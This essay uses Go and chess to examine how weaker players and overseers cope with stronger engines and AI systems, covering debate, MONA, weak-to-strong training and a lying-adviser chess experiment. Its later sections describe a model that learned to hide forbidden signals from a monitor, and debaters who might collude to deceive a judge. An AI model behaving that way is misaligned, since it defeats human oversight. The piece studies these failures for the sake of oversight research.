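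An engine's records can also help researchers tell whether an old judgement is keeping a move out of the search. KataGo's policy learns from its earlier searches, so it may stop proposing a type of move that those searches repeatedly rated badly. The developers have published networks from throughout its training, so researchers could test the engine as it was at earlier stages, which they can't do with a grandmaster. They could give each network the same position and check whether the value estimate was low before the policy stopped suggesting the move.

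## Preparing to face a stronger player

Records of an engine's search help explain a move after the engine has played it, but someone preparing for a match has to deal with moves nobody has played yet.

### Predicting the win without the moves

In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if you could always predict where a stronger chess player would move, you would be at least as strong, because you could play those moves yourself. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he asks what it then means to believe that Kasparov is better than a lesser grandmaster, since an ordinary player would guess the same next move for both. He answers that the belief lets us predict that the game will end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won, though we can't say which.

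The Elo formula predicts results without using any information about moves. It gives a player rated 400 points above an opponent an expected score of 91 percent.

Being unable to predict a strong player is different from facing a random one. Suppose you assign probabilities to your opponent's possible moves in every position, and the moves you rate at 5 percent are played 5 percent of the time. A machine that chose its moves at random according to your probabilities would play 5 percent moves as often as your opponent does, but it would also play them where they lose a queen, and you would probably win. Your opponent plays them mostly where they work, and you can't tell from your probabilities where that is.

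An engine can surprise and beat a professional who has considered every move it plays. If the professional considers every reasonable move in each position and guesses the engine's choice correctly half the time, the chance of guessing 30 moves in a row is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. Guessing correctly half the time is realistic, since AlphaGo Zero's first choice matched professionals' moves in about half of all positions. The professional therefore can't foresee the course of the game and will lose it through small misjudgements.

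A weaker player should expect to lose equally whether the stronger player's surprising moves had never been thought of or were known and misjudged, so a defeat is not evidence for either explanation. Expecting the stronger player to win with something unimaginable is a further claim.

Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to create, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. In the strong version, we wouldn't recognise that some of those strategies would work even if we saw them in advance. Arbital's example is a person in the tenth century who has to guess how someone in the twentieth might cool a house. They might suggest diverting a stream through the living room, but they wouldn't think of an air conditioner. A drawing of one wouldn't convince them that it would work, because they don't know how pressure affects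 the temperature of a gas.

The air conditioner is therefore unconceived, and it would also fail the showing test. Go players are better off because they know all the rules. The closest equivalent in a board game is probably the 262-move checkmate from a tablebase, where a person can see every legal move and still not understand what the moves are for. But even against a much stronger opponent, a player knows that certain things can't happen. For example, a Go group with two eyes can't be captured.

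### A value for moves one can't name

Halpern and Rêgo extend their model of unawareness, which includes Alice and her missing option, to players who suspect that something is missing. Such a player adds a "virtual move" to their own picture of the game, a branch that stands for whatever the opponent might do at that point. Its payoff is the player's guess at how things would turn out, so the player can compare options in the usual way. An army that can't imagine the enemy's new weapon, but believes there is one, might give that branch such a bad payoff that it prefers to make peace.

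Suppose Black is ahead in a game of Go and can either start a fight or settle the position. After examining every reply that comes to mind, Black expects to win the fight 95 percent of the time against the best one. Settling gives up a few points and leaves an 80 percent chance of winning the game, so on these figures Black should fight.

Now add a virtual move. Let p be the probability that White has a strong reply Black hasn't thought of, and q Black's chance of winning if so. Then

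chance of winning by fighting = 0.95 × (1 − p) + q × p.

This is below 0.80 when p is greater than 0.15 / (0.95 − q), so the decision depends on how bad Black guesses the unknown reply would be.

| Guessed chance of winning after the unknown reply (q) | Settling is better if the reply's probability (p) exceeds |
|---|---|
| 80% | Never better |
| 65% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 0% | 16% |

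Even if the unknown reply would lose the game, Black should fight unless there is at least about a one in six chance that it exists. A vague fear of a stronger opponent therefore does not justify giving up points.

The settled position may also contain an unknown move. If the chance of that is 10 percent, and the move would again leave Black with a 20 percent chance of winning, settling gives Black a 74 percent chance instead of 80. Black should then fight unless p exceeds 28 percent. Giving up points to settle makes sense only if the settled position is less likely to contain an unknown move.

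The method's weakness is that p and q are guesses about something Black can't describe. Past results are a better basis for them than introspection. If Black has won, against similar opponents, only 14 of 20 fights that looked like 95 percent wins, fighting has about a 70 percent chance of success and Black should settle. The decision is the same whether Black lost the other six to moves that never came to mind or to moves that had seemed harmless.

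### Two kinds of preparation

The distinction matters more before the game, when a player can still do something about the cause.

A player who misjudges moves should review the same options with an engine, which can judge them better. Black might learn that a familiar reply, dismissed long ago, cuts the chance of winning the fight from 95 to 60 percent. Settling is then the better choice, and Black can see why without considering a virtual move.

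Simplifying the position does little to prevent misjudgement, because the player uses the same faulty judgement to decide how much simplifying gives up. For example, a professional before 2016 who wanted a quiet game might have given up a corner for a solid wall and mistakenly thought they lost nothing by it.

If the good moves never occur to the player, reassessing the moves they already consider doesn't help. The player needs protection that works against unforeseen moves. A ten-point lead covers any surprise worth less than ten points. Making a group's second eye removes every way of killing it, including the ways the player hasn't seen. Filling in part of the board also leaves the opponent fewer places to play a move the player hasn't foreseen.

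An engine can also help a player prepare for moves they haven't thought of, if they use it to evaluate positions instead of individual moves. Its evaluation of the position at the start of a fight takes account of replies that didn't occur to the player, so the player can learn that the fight is dangerous without finding the move that makes it so. This works only if the engine evaluates the position correctly, and the player can consult it only before the match.

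### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul. He chose to play with two handicap stones. In Kim Eun-young's interview for the *Busan Ilbo* (2026), he says that games without a handicap are still too hard, and that people can barely hold out at that level however well they play.

KataGo also received only half a point of komi. Morse, the teacher who discussed the match with Lantz, values the whole advantage at about 18 or 18.5 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts it at about 17.

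Players had reason to think this wouldn't be enough. Morse says FineArt, another strong engine, regularly gives professionals two stones in casual online games and wins about 90 percent of them, or slightly less against the very best. If Shin had a 10 percent chance of winning each game, he would win at least two out of three less than 3 percent of the time. But those online games allow a minute a move and carry little or no prize money, while Shin had much longer to think and was playing for a large sum and a car.

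IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) reports that Shin had five hours a game, followed by 30 seconds a move, and that KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards and had to play each move within 20 seconds. According to 羊城晚报, KataGo also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking.

Morse says the organisers also left KataGo's handicap mode off. KataGo's developers trained this mode by having a version with a lot of search play against one with much less. The stronger side learned to try aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would find hard to answer. In its normal mode, KataGo has learned from games against an equal, so it hasn't been trained specifically to set problems for a person.

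Shin lost the first game and won the other two. *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026) reports the length of the last game.

| Game | Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 17 | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 2 | July 19 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | July 21 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

### An odd third move

KataGo opened the first game with a three-space high approach, a stone unusually far from the corner stone it was meant to pressure. This was move 3, after Shin's two handicap stones.

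Morse remembers Shin saying in an interview afterwards that he took the move as a sign that KataGo would try to exploit him instead of playing the best moves. He defended too much, and when that left him needing to do more, he overcompensated by going into the centre and starting a fight. IT之家 reports that his estimated chance of winning began at 99 percent, started to fall after move 70, and was below KataGo's by move 102.

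Shin saw the move, and there is no sign that he lost the game by misjudging it. His error was to infer a whole style of play from it. This was a reasonable inference, and Morse made it too. He assumed from the same move that the handicap mode was on, and he still finds the move astoundingly unlikely without it. The choice may have been a fluke, since KataGo's search involves a little randomness in which moves it examines, and nobody has given a better explanation.

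An unfamiliar move can hurt the player facing it by more than it gains on the board. Shin would have done better to treat the move as one stone in a slightly odd place and wait for more evidence before changing his plan.

### Spending a lead on simplicity

For the second game, Shin chose a version of the flying knife, one of the longest and most complicated joseki. He and KataGo followed it until move 53, when it covered almost a quarter of the board and his estimated chance of winning was still 99 percent. He had memorised the answers, which players had worked out earlier with KataGo's help.

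Some invented but plausible numbers show why this helps the player with the handicap. Suppose Shin starts 18.5 points ahead, makes 140 moves, and loses an average of 0.15 points on each.

- If he has to find all 140 moves himself, he loses 21 points and finishes 2.5 behind.
- If he knows 25 of them by heart and they cost nothing, he has 115 left to find. He loses 17.25 points and wins by 1.25.

The memorised sequence can help even if it gains nothing, because it uses up part of the board before the stronger player can apply its strength there.

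Morse adds that KataGo played the sequence because it predicted that a person would go wrong in such a complicated fight. That is doubtful if its handicap mode was off, since its search would then have assumed replies about as good as its own. KataGo probably evaluated the joseki as fair. Its normal settings would not have accounted for the fact that fair exchanges suited Shin, who was ahead and wanted the game to be over.

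Shin can use the same arithmetic later in the game to decide how many points to give up for a simpler position. If a solid move reduces his average loss from 0.15 to 0.10 points per move over his last 60 moves, it saves him 3 points, so he should be willing to play it if it gives up less than 3.

At move 160 of the second game, Shin did the reverse and cut off some of White's stones in the centre. This raised his lead from 6 to 8 points but complicated the position. His estimated chance of winning slipped from 99 to 98 percent, and later fell as low as 89 percent when KataGo counterattacked. He told reporters that for a time he had thought he was going to lose. He found the right sequence and won, but the two extra points had not been worth the risk.

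He was more careful in the third game. He said he planned to avoid fighting and hold secure territory, 凤凰网 reported. At move 80 he began an attack that built up a large black area from the top into the centre, and he turned that area into territory. He told the *Busan Ilbo* that he already felt sure before move 100 that he would win, because the shape of the territories no longer seemed likely to change much.

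Shin finished only about 7 points below his starting advantage. Over about 110 moves, that is a net loss of 0.06 points a move, compared with about 0.1 in the second game. Morse couldn't find anything he would call a mistake. He thinks Shin gave up most of the points on purpose to make the rest of the game easier.

Taken literally, a loss of 7 points would mean that Shin could have played a close game against KataGo with no handicap except the absence of komi. Morse makes this calculation but doesn't believe the result, and apparently Shin doesn't either. A player who is 18 points ahead can keep giving up small amounts to avoid every fight, but would lose an even game that way.

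KataGo's settings also matter. Morse thinks it might have won the second game in handicap mode, and when people ran it at home with far more search, it chose different moves in the decisive fight. The sponsors have talked about turning on handicap mode and letting KataGo compute during Shin's turns in a match next year.

Shin used both kinds of preparation. Keeping a margin and shrinking the board protected him against moves he couldn't foresee. But the joseki was safe to play only because he had studied it with a better judge, and he needed good judgement to know which small losses he could accept. So his success doesn't show whether unforeseen moves or misjudged ones were the greater problem for him.

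### Kasparov's reading of Deep Blue

羊城晚报 points out that when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, human opponents are almost certain that it has a follow-up ready. They are usually right, but the belief changes how they play and can stop them from checking whether the follow-up exists.

The best-known example is Kasparov's match against Deep Blue in 1997, which the statistician Nate Silver describes in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Near the end of the first game, Deep Blue was losing and made a rook move that did not help it. It resigned after Kasparov's reply. That evening, Kasparov and his team tried to explain the rook move. They found that the more natural move also lost, though only after a long sequence, and they wondered whether Deep Blue had calculated a checkmate 20 or more moves ahead.

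Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, told Nate Silver that the move came from a bug. The program had failed to settle on a move, so it had picked one at random.

In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to go after pawns with its queen and made a quiet bishop move that kept Kasparov's pieces shut in. Few people expected a computer to play like that. Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move, but by the next day analysts had found that he could probably have drawn by checking the white king repeatedly. One explanation is that he didn't look hard enough for the draw because he assumed such a powerful machine wouldn't have allowed one. The next three games were drawn, and Kasparov lost the sixth and final game in 19 moves.

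A good deal supports the story. Kasparov was one of the best calculators in chess history, yet other people found the draw within hours. His team's explanation of the rook move is the kind that would have made him trust the machine too much.

It is much harder to show that the bug decided anything. Kasparov's complaints during the match were about the second game, not the first. He asked to see records of how Deep Blue had chosen its moves and hinted that a person had intervened. The bishop move alone was impressive enough to explain his reaction. He had also been defending a difficult position for hours, and tired players sometimes resign drawn games against human opponents too.

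Kasparov lost the second game partly because he overestimated Deep Blue, and he lost the final game partly because he made the opposite mistake. He allowed a well-known knight sacrifice, apparently because he expected that a computer would not give up a piece for a long-term attack. Deep Blue played it at once because its human helpers had put the move in its opening library.

In any case, the rook move was poor evidence of how far ahead the program could see, because every move in a lost position is bad. A player can trust a stronger opponent in general and still check when checking takes little effort. Kasparov had almost nothing to lose by looking for the draw for a few more minutes, but he resigned and lost half a point.

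### How far board games generalise

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the chess argument beyond games in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that just as someone playing Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing how, people can expect to lose a conflict with a machine superintelligence even if they can't describe how it would win.

The argument may be stronger outside games, partly because nobody has a complete list of the rules there. An army, company or government can't list everything an opponent might do, so the air conditioner is a better comparison for them than move 37.

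Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI Will Change the World, but Won't Take It Over by Playing "3-Dimensional Chess"* (2022) that real events are too chaotic for very long plans to be worth much. In chess, a player who sees 20 moves ahead beats one who sees 10, because nothing unexpected happens on the board in between. A 20-year plan for an economy may be no better than a series of short ones, however intelligent the planner.

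Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They consider chess unusual because human limitations matter so much in it. They think much of the error in forecasting political events or persuading people is unavoidable, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. On this view, superhuman play in board games doesn't imply unlimited power elsewhere, because the room for improvement varies by activity.

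Even a perfect Go player seems likely to have only a limited advantage over Shin. Morse believes that KataGo is within one full stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, and he would be surprised if a perfect player gained more than komi against it. Adding 14 points to the 18.5 that Shin received gives about 32, or 9 percent of the board's 361 points.

Morse's main evidence is that the top engines can barely beat one another. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because engines that share a blind spot, as they did with circular groups, can keep playing close games without anyone noticing it. A perfect player would know every such weakness, though the perfect player Morse has in mind doesn't specifically look for KataGo's.

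A handicap worth about 5 percent of the board was enough for Shin, the best human player, to win two games out of three against KataGo, which he couldn't hope to beat on equal terms. Sceptics can reasonably reply to the chess argument that real conflicts seldom begin from equal positions, and that greater resources can make up for less skill. But Shin needed the advantage before the game started, because he could not have won it from KataGo by playing well.

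Which explanation of the surprising moves is right also affects how far the engines' advantage would extend beyond games. If engines are strong mainly because they judge familiar options better, that judgement comes from millions of games that each ended in an exact result. Few activities outside games provide feedback like that, so the advantage would probably spread slowly. If engines are strong because they find options nobody has thought of, their advantage could be larger where there are more options and nobody knows them all.

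Morse expects AI to become as good in other fields as KataGo is at Go, though not soon in most of them. He also expects it to remain fallible, as KataGo is. Shin did not have to rely on that fallibility alone. He had picked his own handicap, the organisers had limited KataGo's thinking time, and neither player could change the rules once the game had begun. A person facing a stronger opponent outside a game may have none of these protections, and the opponent may decide when the contest starts.

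## Overseeing a player stronger than oneself

Shin Jin-seo had to accept whatever KataGo played, but an overseer can refuse a move. Suppose a strong amateur lets an engine choose the moves in a game of Go but checks each one before it is played, and replaces any they veto with a move of their own.

### What the errors cost

Suppose the engine proposes 100 moves in a game. Ninety-five are as good as any on the board, and five lose 5 points each, perhaps because the engine has a blind spot or somebody tampered with it. The overseer's own moves lose 0.3 points on average. Approving everything would lose 25 points.

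Suppose the overseer misjudges moves, vetoing 20 percent of the good ones and passing 40 percent of the bad ones. The game then costs 16.6 points:

- Vetoing 19 good moves costs 19 × 0.3 = 5.7 points.
- Vetoing three bad moves costs 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 points, because the replacements aren't perfect.
- Passing two bad moves costs 2 × 5 = 10 points.

This overseer helps only because the engine errs fairly often. If the engine made one bad move in 100, approving everything would lose 5 points, while the same overseer would lose about 8, mostly by vetoing good moves. At this overseer's error rates, oversight helps only when more than about 2 percent of the engine's moves are bad. An overseer whose skill stays the same should therefore interfere less as the engine improves, unless the engine's remaining errors lose very many points. If each bad move lost 50 points, oversight would help once one move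 in 500 was bad.

Now suppose the overseer has perfect judgement but an incomplete list of things to check, such as whether the opponent can cut the stones apart and whether each group can make two eyes. Three of the five bad moves fail for a reason on the list, so the overseer replaces them and loses 0.9 points. The other two fail because of a reply the overseer has never thought of, so the overseer allows both, and the total loss is 10.9 points.

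Checking the list more carefully would not save any of the remaining 10 points. The overseer may not suspect a problem, because they caught every bad move they could have caught. They will also approve a mediocre move if every alternative they can think of is worse.

Overall accuracy isn't enough to show which error an overseer makes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looks at cases where a person's initial decision differed from an AI's recommendation, and calculates separately how often people accepted the advice when it was right and when it was wrong. A Go overseer could do the same by writing down their own candidate moves, and the dangers they had checked for, before seeing the engine's choice. If they then accept a bad move, the notes show whether they had checked for its danger.

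### Help with judging

The simplest way to help a weak judge assess a move is to show how the game continues. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses Go as its example. If AlphaZero shows someone a move, they can't tell how good it is unless they are about as strong as AlphaZero. But a second copy of AlphaZero can answer with its best countermove, and the two copies can play to the end of the game, when even a novice can count the score. One game doesn't prove that the original move was best, because the losing copy may have gone wrong later, but it is good evidence if both copies play well.

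Irving and colleagues want to do the same with arguments. Two AI systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which was more truthful and useful. Developers train both systems to win. The method relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. In one of their examples, a person choosing a holiday prefers Bali to Alaska, until one debater points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time. The other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hadn't thought of either fact, so a debate can also add things missing from an overseer's list, provided one of the debaters knows them and gains by mentioning them.

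"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. The liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4 percent of the time. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, which made the judge's job easier than it would be in most arguments.

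Asking one engine to defend its own move is less reliable than having two engines debate it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were less accurate than when two advisers debated. With human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A second engine helps largely because it can point out what the first omitted.

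Newer results on debate are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debate on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped human judges, especially the less confident ones. When language models judged, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested debate as one of four games between an overseer and a stronger system. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), overseers did best in debate at any gap in ability, but in all four games they succeeded less often as the gap grew.

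Debate also depends on the two sides opposing each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* warns that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Even without cooperating, they could leave an error unexposed if they shared a blind spot. For example, if two copies of KataGo both wrongly evaluated a circular group as safe, a debate between them probably wouldn't reveal the mistake.

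Irving and colleagues worry that judges may have belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already agrees with its conclusion. A judge who is certain that fifth-line shoulder hits are bad might dismiss every argument for one and change their mind only after seeing the final score.

### Help with missing options

If an overseer judges moves well but considers too few of them, the obvious remedy is to have an engine suggest more. The engine could show its five best moves and the opponent's five best replies to each, including some that people rarely play. This might well have revealed the two unforeseen replies in the example.

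A list of candidate moves would do little for an overseer who misjudges them. A professional in 2015 could have seen the early 3-3 invasion at the top of such a list and rejected it at once.

The other remedy is to limit what the engine may do. A rule might, for example, forbid it to leave any group of more than ten stones without a clear way to make two eyes, which guards against unforeseen attacks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, suggest similar limits outside games, such as keeping a program that manages a data centre within a safe range of settings, or preventing one that operates a computer from permanently deleting files. They note that this works only where people already know which actions are dangerous.

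Such a rule doesn't help anyone choose among the moves it permits. A person with poor judgement may also set the limit in the wrong place. A ban on shoulder hits above the fourth line would have looked like common sense in 2016, but it would have prevented AlphaGo from playing move 37.

| Remedy | Overseer misjudges the move | Overseer hasn't thought of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Playing the line out | Shows the result, if the line is long enough | Helps only if the engine plays the missing reply |
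| Debate with a second engine | Exposes the overseer's verdict to a rebuttal | Helps only if a debater knows the danger |
| A longer list of moves and replies | No help | Can supply what was missing |
| Limits on permitted moves | No help with moves still allowed | Can block dangers nobody foresaw |

### Honest and dishonest advisers

*Deception Chess*, an experiment on the internet forum LessWrong, tested whether a weak player could benefit from stronger advisers when some of them were lying. Three people advised a player called Alex in a game against a chess program. One was honest and the other two wanted Alex to lose. Everyone talked in the same chat, and Alex knew that some advisers were lying but not which ones.

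The organiser, who was also the honest adviser, put Alex's rating at very roughly 800 to 900, the advisers' at 1500 to 1600 and the program's at 1200 to 1300. Alex won with the advisers' help, but on those guesses would have scored about 9 percent against the program without it.

Alex concentrated on judging the suggested moves rather than on working out which advisers to trust. The advisers proposed many moves that Alex wouldn't otherwise have considered but recognised as good, so these were unconceived moves that passed the showing test. At this gap in skill, Alex's main problem seems to have been considering too few moves rather than judging them poorly, so the extra suggestions helped even though some came from dishonest advisers.

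Three moments in the game show how hard it was to tell good advice from bad:

- At move 17, a dishonest adviser suggested advancing a pawn. The honest adviser had looked at two replies, both good for Alex, and missed the one the program played. This was Alex's first big mistake.
- At move 21, the honest adviser recommended a strong-looking queen move. A dishonest adviser also thought it best, so he talked Alex out of it by inventing a danger that the queen would get trapped. An engine later showed that the danger was real.
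- At move 30, the honest adviser suggested a pawn sacrifice that he thought would win simply. Everyone found it suspicious, and Alex played something else.

After the game, Alex thought there was a 70 percent chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had spent most of the game giving good advice to build trust, and the program collapsed before he could exploit that trust. The honest adviser wondered whether he should have avoided suggesting moves that looked suspicious. If advisers are rewarded for being believed, they will learn to avoid such moves, and the overseer will see fewer of the surprising good ones.

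The organiser held only one more game. This time the player was new to chess, and the advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. The player was short of time and confused about the notation, and he lost. At the decisive moment he followed a liar's advice to capture a piece in the corner and lost his queen as a result, although the honest adviser had called the move a horrible blunder. Yet he was better than Alex at spotting the liars. He was already sure about one, and he correctly picked out the other once he learned that there were two.

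The advisers in the second game could rarely explain anything more than one or two moves ahead, so they argued from general principles. The honest adviser found it harder to justify his suggestions that way. This fits the idea that a wider gap in skill damages judgement first, but it is little more than an anecdote, since it rests on two games with different players and a confused beginner.

### Moves that a weaker player can follow up

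A good move can be the wrong choice for someone who can't find the follow-up. An overseer who approves ten moves of a plan and vetoes the eleventh can face this problem, because they may not know how to continue.

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built chess engines to cope with this. They paired each engine with Maia, a program that imitates human players, in this case those at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. Each pair played against another copy of Maia teamed with Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. In one format, a coin toss before every move decided which partner would play it. In the other, called hand and brain, the strong partner named a type of piece and the weak one chose the move.

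The best engine in the coin-toss format looked two turns ahead, one by each side, and allowed for the chance that a weak player might make either move. Its team scored 66.5 percent against Leela's team, although it scored only 14 percent against Leela in ordinary chess. In hand and brain, the best engine scored about 60 percent, although on its own it scored just 0.5 percent against Leela.

In the coin-toss games, the best engine's own moves gave up an average of 0.21 percentage points more winning chance than Leela's, but its partner's moves gave up 0.84 points less than those of Leela's partner. Part of that second difference came from the engine setting problems that confused Maia on the other team, rather than from helping its own partner. Hamade and colleagues didn't test the engines with people, but with models of 23 individual players as partners, the median score was 53.3 percent.

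Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on people in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. Their program recommends the move with the best expected result if the person then plays on without help. Suppose one move gives an 80 percent chance of winning with perfect play afterwards but 45 percent with this person playing, and another gives 70 percent with perfect play and 55 percent with this person. A normal engine would recommend the first move, and their program would recommend the second.

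The program estimates what would happen after each move using a model trained on 256 million positions from games by players of all levels. When it can intervene only occasionally, it does so where its advice most improves the person's expected result. In a study of 20 players and 600 games, this advice significantly improved the results of weak and mid-level players. For strong players, it did as well as advice from Stockfish. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) supports the reasoning, concluding that most players can't follow the lines that engine evaluations depend on.

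When an overseer may have to take over, researchers studying the overseer's errors should therefore compare each vetoed move with the overseer's own choice twice, once with the engine continuing the game and once with the overseer continuing it.

Hamade and colleagues propose calling a move interpretable if a weaker player can follow it up effectively. This is easy to measure, but it doesn't show that the player understands the move. A novice can follow up a move successfully without knowing why it worked, and would be no better at noticing when a similar move was bad.

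### Training a stronger player on a weaker one's verdicts

Developers also use people's verdicts as training data, and then the overseer's errors can become the engine's. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with language models in both roles. One of their tasks was to find the best first move in chess puzzles:

1. They trained a small model on puzzles with the correct answers.
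2. The small model answered new puzzles, making many mistakes.
3. They trained a large model on the small model's answers.
4. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers.

They then measured how much of the gap between the small model and the correctly trained large one the third step had recovered:

gap recovered = (large model taught by small − small model) / (large model taught correctly − small model).

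If the small model solved 30 percent of puzzles, the correctly taught model solved 70 percent, and the model taught by the small one solved 50 percent, the share of the gap recovered would be one half.

In chess, large students recovered almost nothing with the smallest teachers, but students close in size to their teachers sometimes recovered more than 40 percent. For any given teacher, the share fell as the student grew, whereas on language tasks it rose. Using two models of intermediate size, each teaching the next, worked better than having the small teacher train the large student directly.

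The models had already been trained on a great deal of human writing, which may include good chess. Burns and colleagues warn that this could make their results too optimistic, because a weak teacher only has to draw out knowledge the student already has. A move like AlphaGo's 37th would not be in the human record, so the student would have less prior knowledge to counter a teacher who disliked it.

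Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, got much better results from similar puzzles by discarding the teacher's least reliable answers. They trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether its answer was right. In one family of models, the teacher solved only 6.9 percent of the test puzzles. The largest student solved 38.1 percent after training on a random selection of the teacher's answers, 44.1 percent after training on the answers the network rated most likely to be right, and 39.9 percent after training on the same number of official answers.

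Part of the explanation is that the trusted answers came from easier puzzles. Stockfish also rated some of the teacher's supposed errors as better than the official solution. The filter helped much less in another family of models, where the largest student reached 41.5 percent, compared with 54.5 percent with official answers.

For a human overseer, the equivalent would be to know which of one's own verdicts are reliable and withhold the rest. This reduces misjudgement, but it doesn't supply any ideas, and it removes the positions that the teacher can't judge reliably. The filter also has to learn from puzzles with known answers. An engine that could detect when its own analysis was unreliable could help by directing the overseer's attention, but *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, finds that work on this question is much less developed for engines than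 for people.

### Approving only what a person can foresee

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose training an AI so that it has no reason to learn plans people don't understand. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later, whether or not anyone can see why. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), ignores later rewards. It chooses the action a in situation s that maximises

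immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The AI can still learn long plans, but only when each step looks useful to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant based on its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor didn't catch the hints. Under MONA, the model didn't learn to do this, because a slanted summary earned no extra approval when the model wrote it.

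MONA protects against bad plans that the overseer has never thought of. For example, nobody had to put "slanted tone" on a list of things to check. But MONA doesn't protect against a single bad action that the overseer thinks is good, and the overseer still needs better judgement to catch one.

The best remedy for bad judgement in Go, playing lines out to the end before approving a move, is risky here. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on results in a similar way, by letting a fixed copy of the model decide each loan from the summary and scoring its decision. The hidden signals came back. Judging by results does no harm in Go, because a higher final score is exactly what the players want, but in the loan task the score rewarded something the designers had tried to forbid.

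Farquhar and colleagues say that move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, for a MONA-trained program to learn, because its value surprised people. How far that is true depends on why people were surprised.

If professionals misjudged the move, they would give it a low forecast, and training would teach the program to avoid it. The program would also learn their smaller misjudgements. If they overvalued walls, for example, it would build walls. Avoiding one famous move would matter little, especially as KataGo rates other moves about as good. The smaller misjudgements would matter more, because the program would lose a fraction of a point on each of dozens of ordinary moves.

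If professionals simply hadn't thought of the move, MONA might not exclude it, because the overseer rates what the program proposes and doesn't have to come up with it. The rating depends largely on what the overseer forecasts. In the strictest version, overseers ask whether the move would help them if they finished the game themselves, and a stone that plays no part in their own plans would score badly. In a looser version, they ask how useful the move will be if the program plays on. Fan Hui, who took about ten seconds to see how move 37 fitted into the game, might have approved it on that basis, but Redmond, who thought it was a transmission error, probably wouldn't have.

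So MONA excludes moves whose value people can't see even when shown them, and these aren't necessarily the moves nobody thought of. Farquhar and colleagues expect the looser version to be the right choice in many cases, because people can evaluate plans they could not have devised. They think it could still produce superhuman performance. One could also let ordinary training count the next few steps before the forecast takes over, but Wu estimates that the value of move 37 emerged over 50 to 100 moves, far beyond those few steps.

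In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they considered too limited to justify the loss of performance. They would accept that loss when a system's hidden plans could do serious damage and nobody could reliably detect them.

### Whether the engine can explain itself

How much good play is lost under MONA depends on how much of it people can come to understand. An optimist would say that most machine strategies make sense once somebody explains them. Discovering an algorithm for a quantum computer is extremely hard, but a half-hour video can give a layperson some idea of how the algorithm works. If strategies are usually like that, requiring an AI to explain its plans before acting would weaken its play only slightly.

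Board games offer some support for this. Li Zhe's account of the 3-3 invasion, in which White's wall became a target, helped other professionals use the move. Uberdude's one-sentence rule about wedges picked out good and bad examples in old games.

Wu doubts that it works for move 37. He thinks any practical verbal account of such an intuitive choice would satisfy people's curiosity without giving the real reason. He also thinks professionals who now have a better feel for such positions got it mostly from practice and feedback with engines, rather than from reasons they could state. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts also learned from examples, without a verbal explanation.

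Hamade and colleagues give a theoretical reason for caution. Computer scientists believe that evaluating positions in games like chess lies outside NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have short proofs that are quick to check. If so, some good moves in the general versions of these games have no short proof. Irving and colleagues see debate as a way around this. In theory, if the debaters were perfect, a judge could reach the right answer by checking a single line of argument, even when the full justification is too large for anyone to read. The judge would then know that the move was good but might still not know why.

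An overseer can test whether an explanation is useful without knowing whether it is the engine's real reason. Suppose they approve 8 of 20 good moves of some type and 8 of 20 bad ones that look similar. After hearing the explanation, they judge 20 more of each in new positions. If they approve 16 good moves and 4 bad ones, the explanation has helped them tell good moves from bad. If they approve 16 of each, it has only made them more trusting, including of bad moves.

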